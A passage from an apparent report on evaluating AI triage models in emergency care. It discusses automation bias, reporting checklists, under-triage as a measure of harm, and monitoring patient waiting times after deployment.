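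The opposite danger is that clinicians follow advice too readily, and the clearest experiment on this comes from radiology. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI and were wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the drop won't be the same size in triage. But a triage nurse has less time per patient than a radiologist, and probably less chance to notice a wrong suggestion.

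The problem is even larger when the user has no training. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* discusses a randomized study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to decide where to seek care. The models gave accurate triage advice when they received the scenarios directly, but much less accurate advice when people described the symptoms themselves. People left out information and misread the answers.

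A hospital can reduce the risk through its choice of interface. If nurses enter their own level before they see the model's, they can't copy it, and the hospital keeps an independent record of their judgment. If the software may only suggest moving a patient up, the model can't lower a level the nurse got right. But the urgent area would then receive 27 more patients a day than now (third row of the table), so a department that wants this arrangement needs a model with far fewer false alarms.

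### What reporting guidance asks for

The main checklist for studies of clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. Under it, researchers should explain how they chose any thresholds, say whether they corrected for class imbalance and recalibrated afterwards, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important patient subgroups. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the checklist to language models. Under CONSORT-AI, reports of randomized trials should include an analysis of the system's errors, or a reason for not having done one.

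None of them requires a triage study to report under-triage at each level. Researchers could satisfy TRIPOD+AI by reporting accuracy and AUROC for the whole test set and for men and women separately, without stating how many level 1 patients the model missed. That is understandable because the guidance covers all of medicine, where most models answer a yes-or-no question, but someone buying a triage model has to ask separately for a table of under-triage by level. Researchers also often omit items the checklists request, such as calibration, which Ashour and El-Banna found incompletely reported in studies of triage models.

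### Is under-triage a good measure of harm?

There is a serious argument that counting missed triage levels measures the wrong thing. *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* states that triage "is not intended to predict patient outcomes". Few patients placed too low come to harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. Part of the spread seems to come from definitions, since the study reporting 2% counted only errors that could cause harm. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. In one study, 11% of assessments were too low, but none of these involved life-threatening symptoms.

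The way departments work also protects patients. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observation of three Danish departments, found that staff negotiate a patient's priority as they go rather than settling it in a single act of classification. A patient given level 3 on arrival may see a doctor early because a passing nurse is worried by how she looks. A retrospective test scores only the first label, so it leaves out these later changes, as well as the ECG protocols that kept under-triaged heart attack patients in California from being delayed.

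Patient flow also affects safety. A model that under-triages slightly more patients but shortens everyone's stay by 16 minutes may make the department safer overall, but the confusion matrix would show only the extra errors. By this argument, a hospital that rejects a model for exceeding a limit on under-triage could end up with longer queues and more harm.

The argument is right that an under-triage rate doesn't convert into a number of injured patients, but this is a weaker reason to stop measuring the rate. The review covers rule-based tools for primary care, where emergencies are rare, and its studies were small. The study with the lowest rate found no serious events in 581 assessments, which rules out only rates above about 0.5%. In a department with 200 visits a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean one patient every day. Passing nurses may also rescue fewer under-triaged patients if staff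 come to trust the software's triage level.

Deaths are too rare to replace under-triage as the main outcome in most tests. To detect a fall in mortality from 1% to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group, or more than fifty times as many patients overall as MARS-ED. Waiting for such a result before deciding whether to deploy a model is impractical for a hospital.

Waiting time is a better measure for the supervised stage, because under-triage harms patients mostly through delay. The hospital can record how many minutes each patient waits for a clinician, then compare waits before and after the model is introduced for patients the panel later places in level 1 or 2. If the model under-triages more of these patients but clinicians see them just as quickly, the department's other safeguards are working. If their waits grow while the average wait falls, the model is making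 the department faster at the expense of its sickest patients, and the hospital should switch it off.
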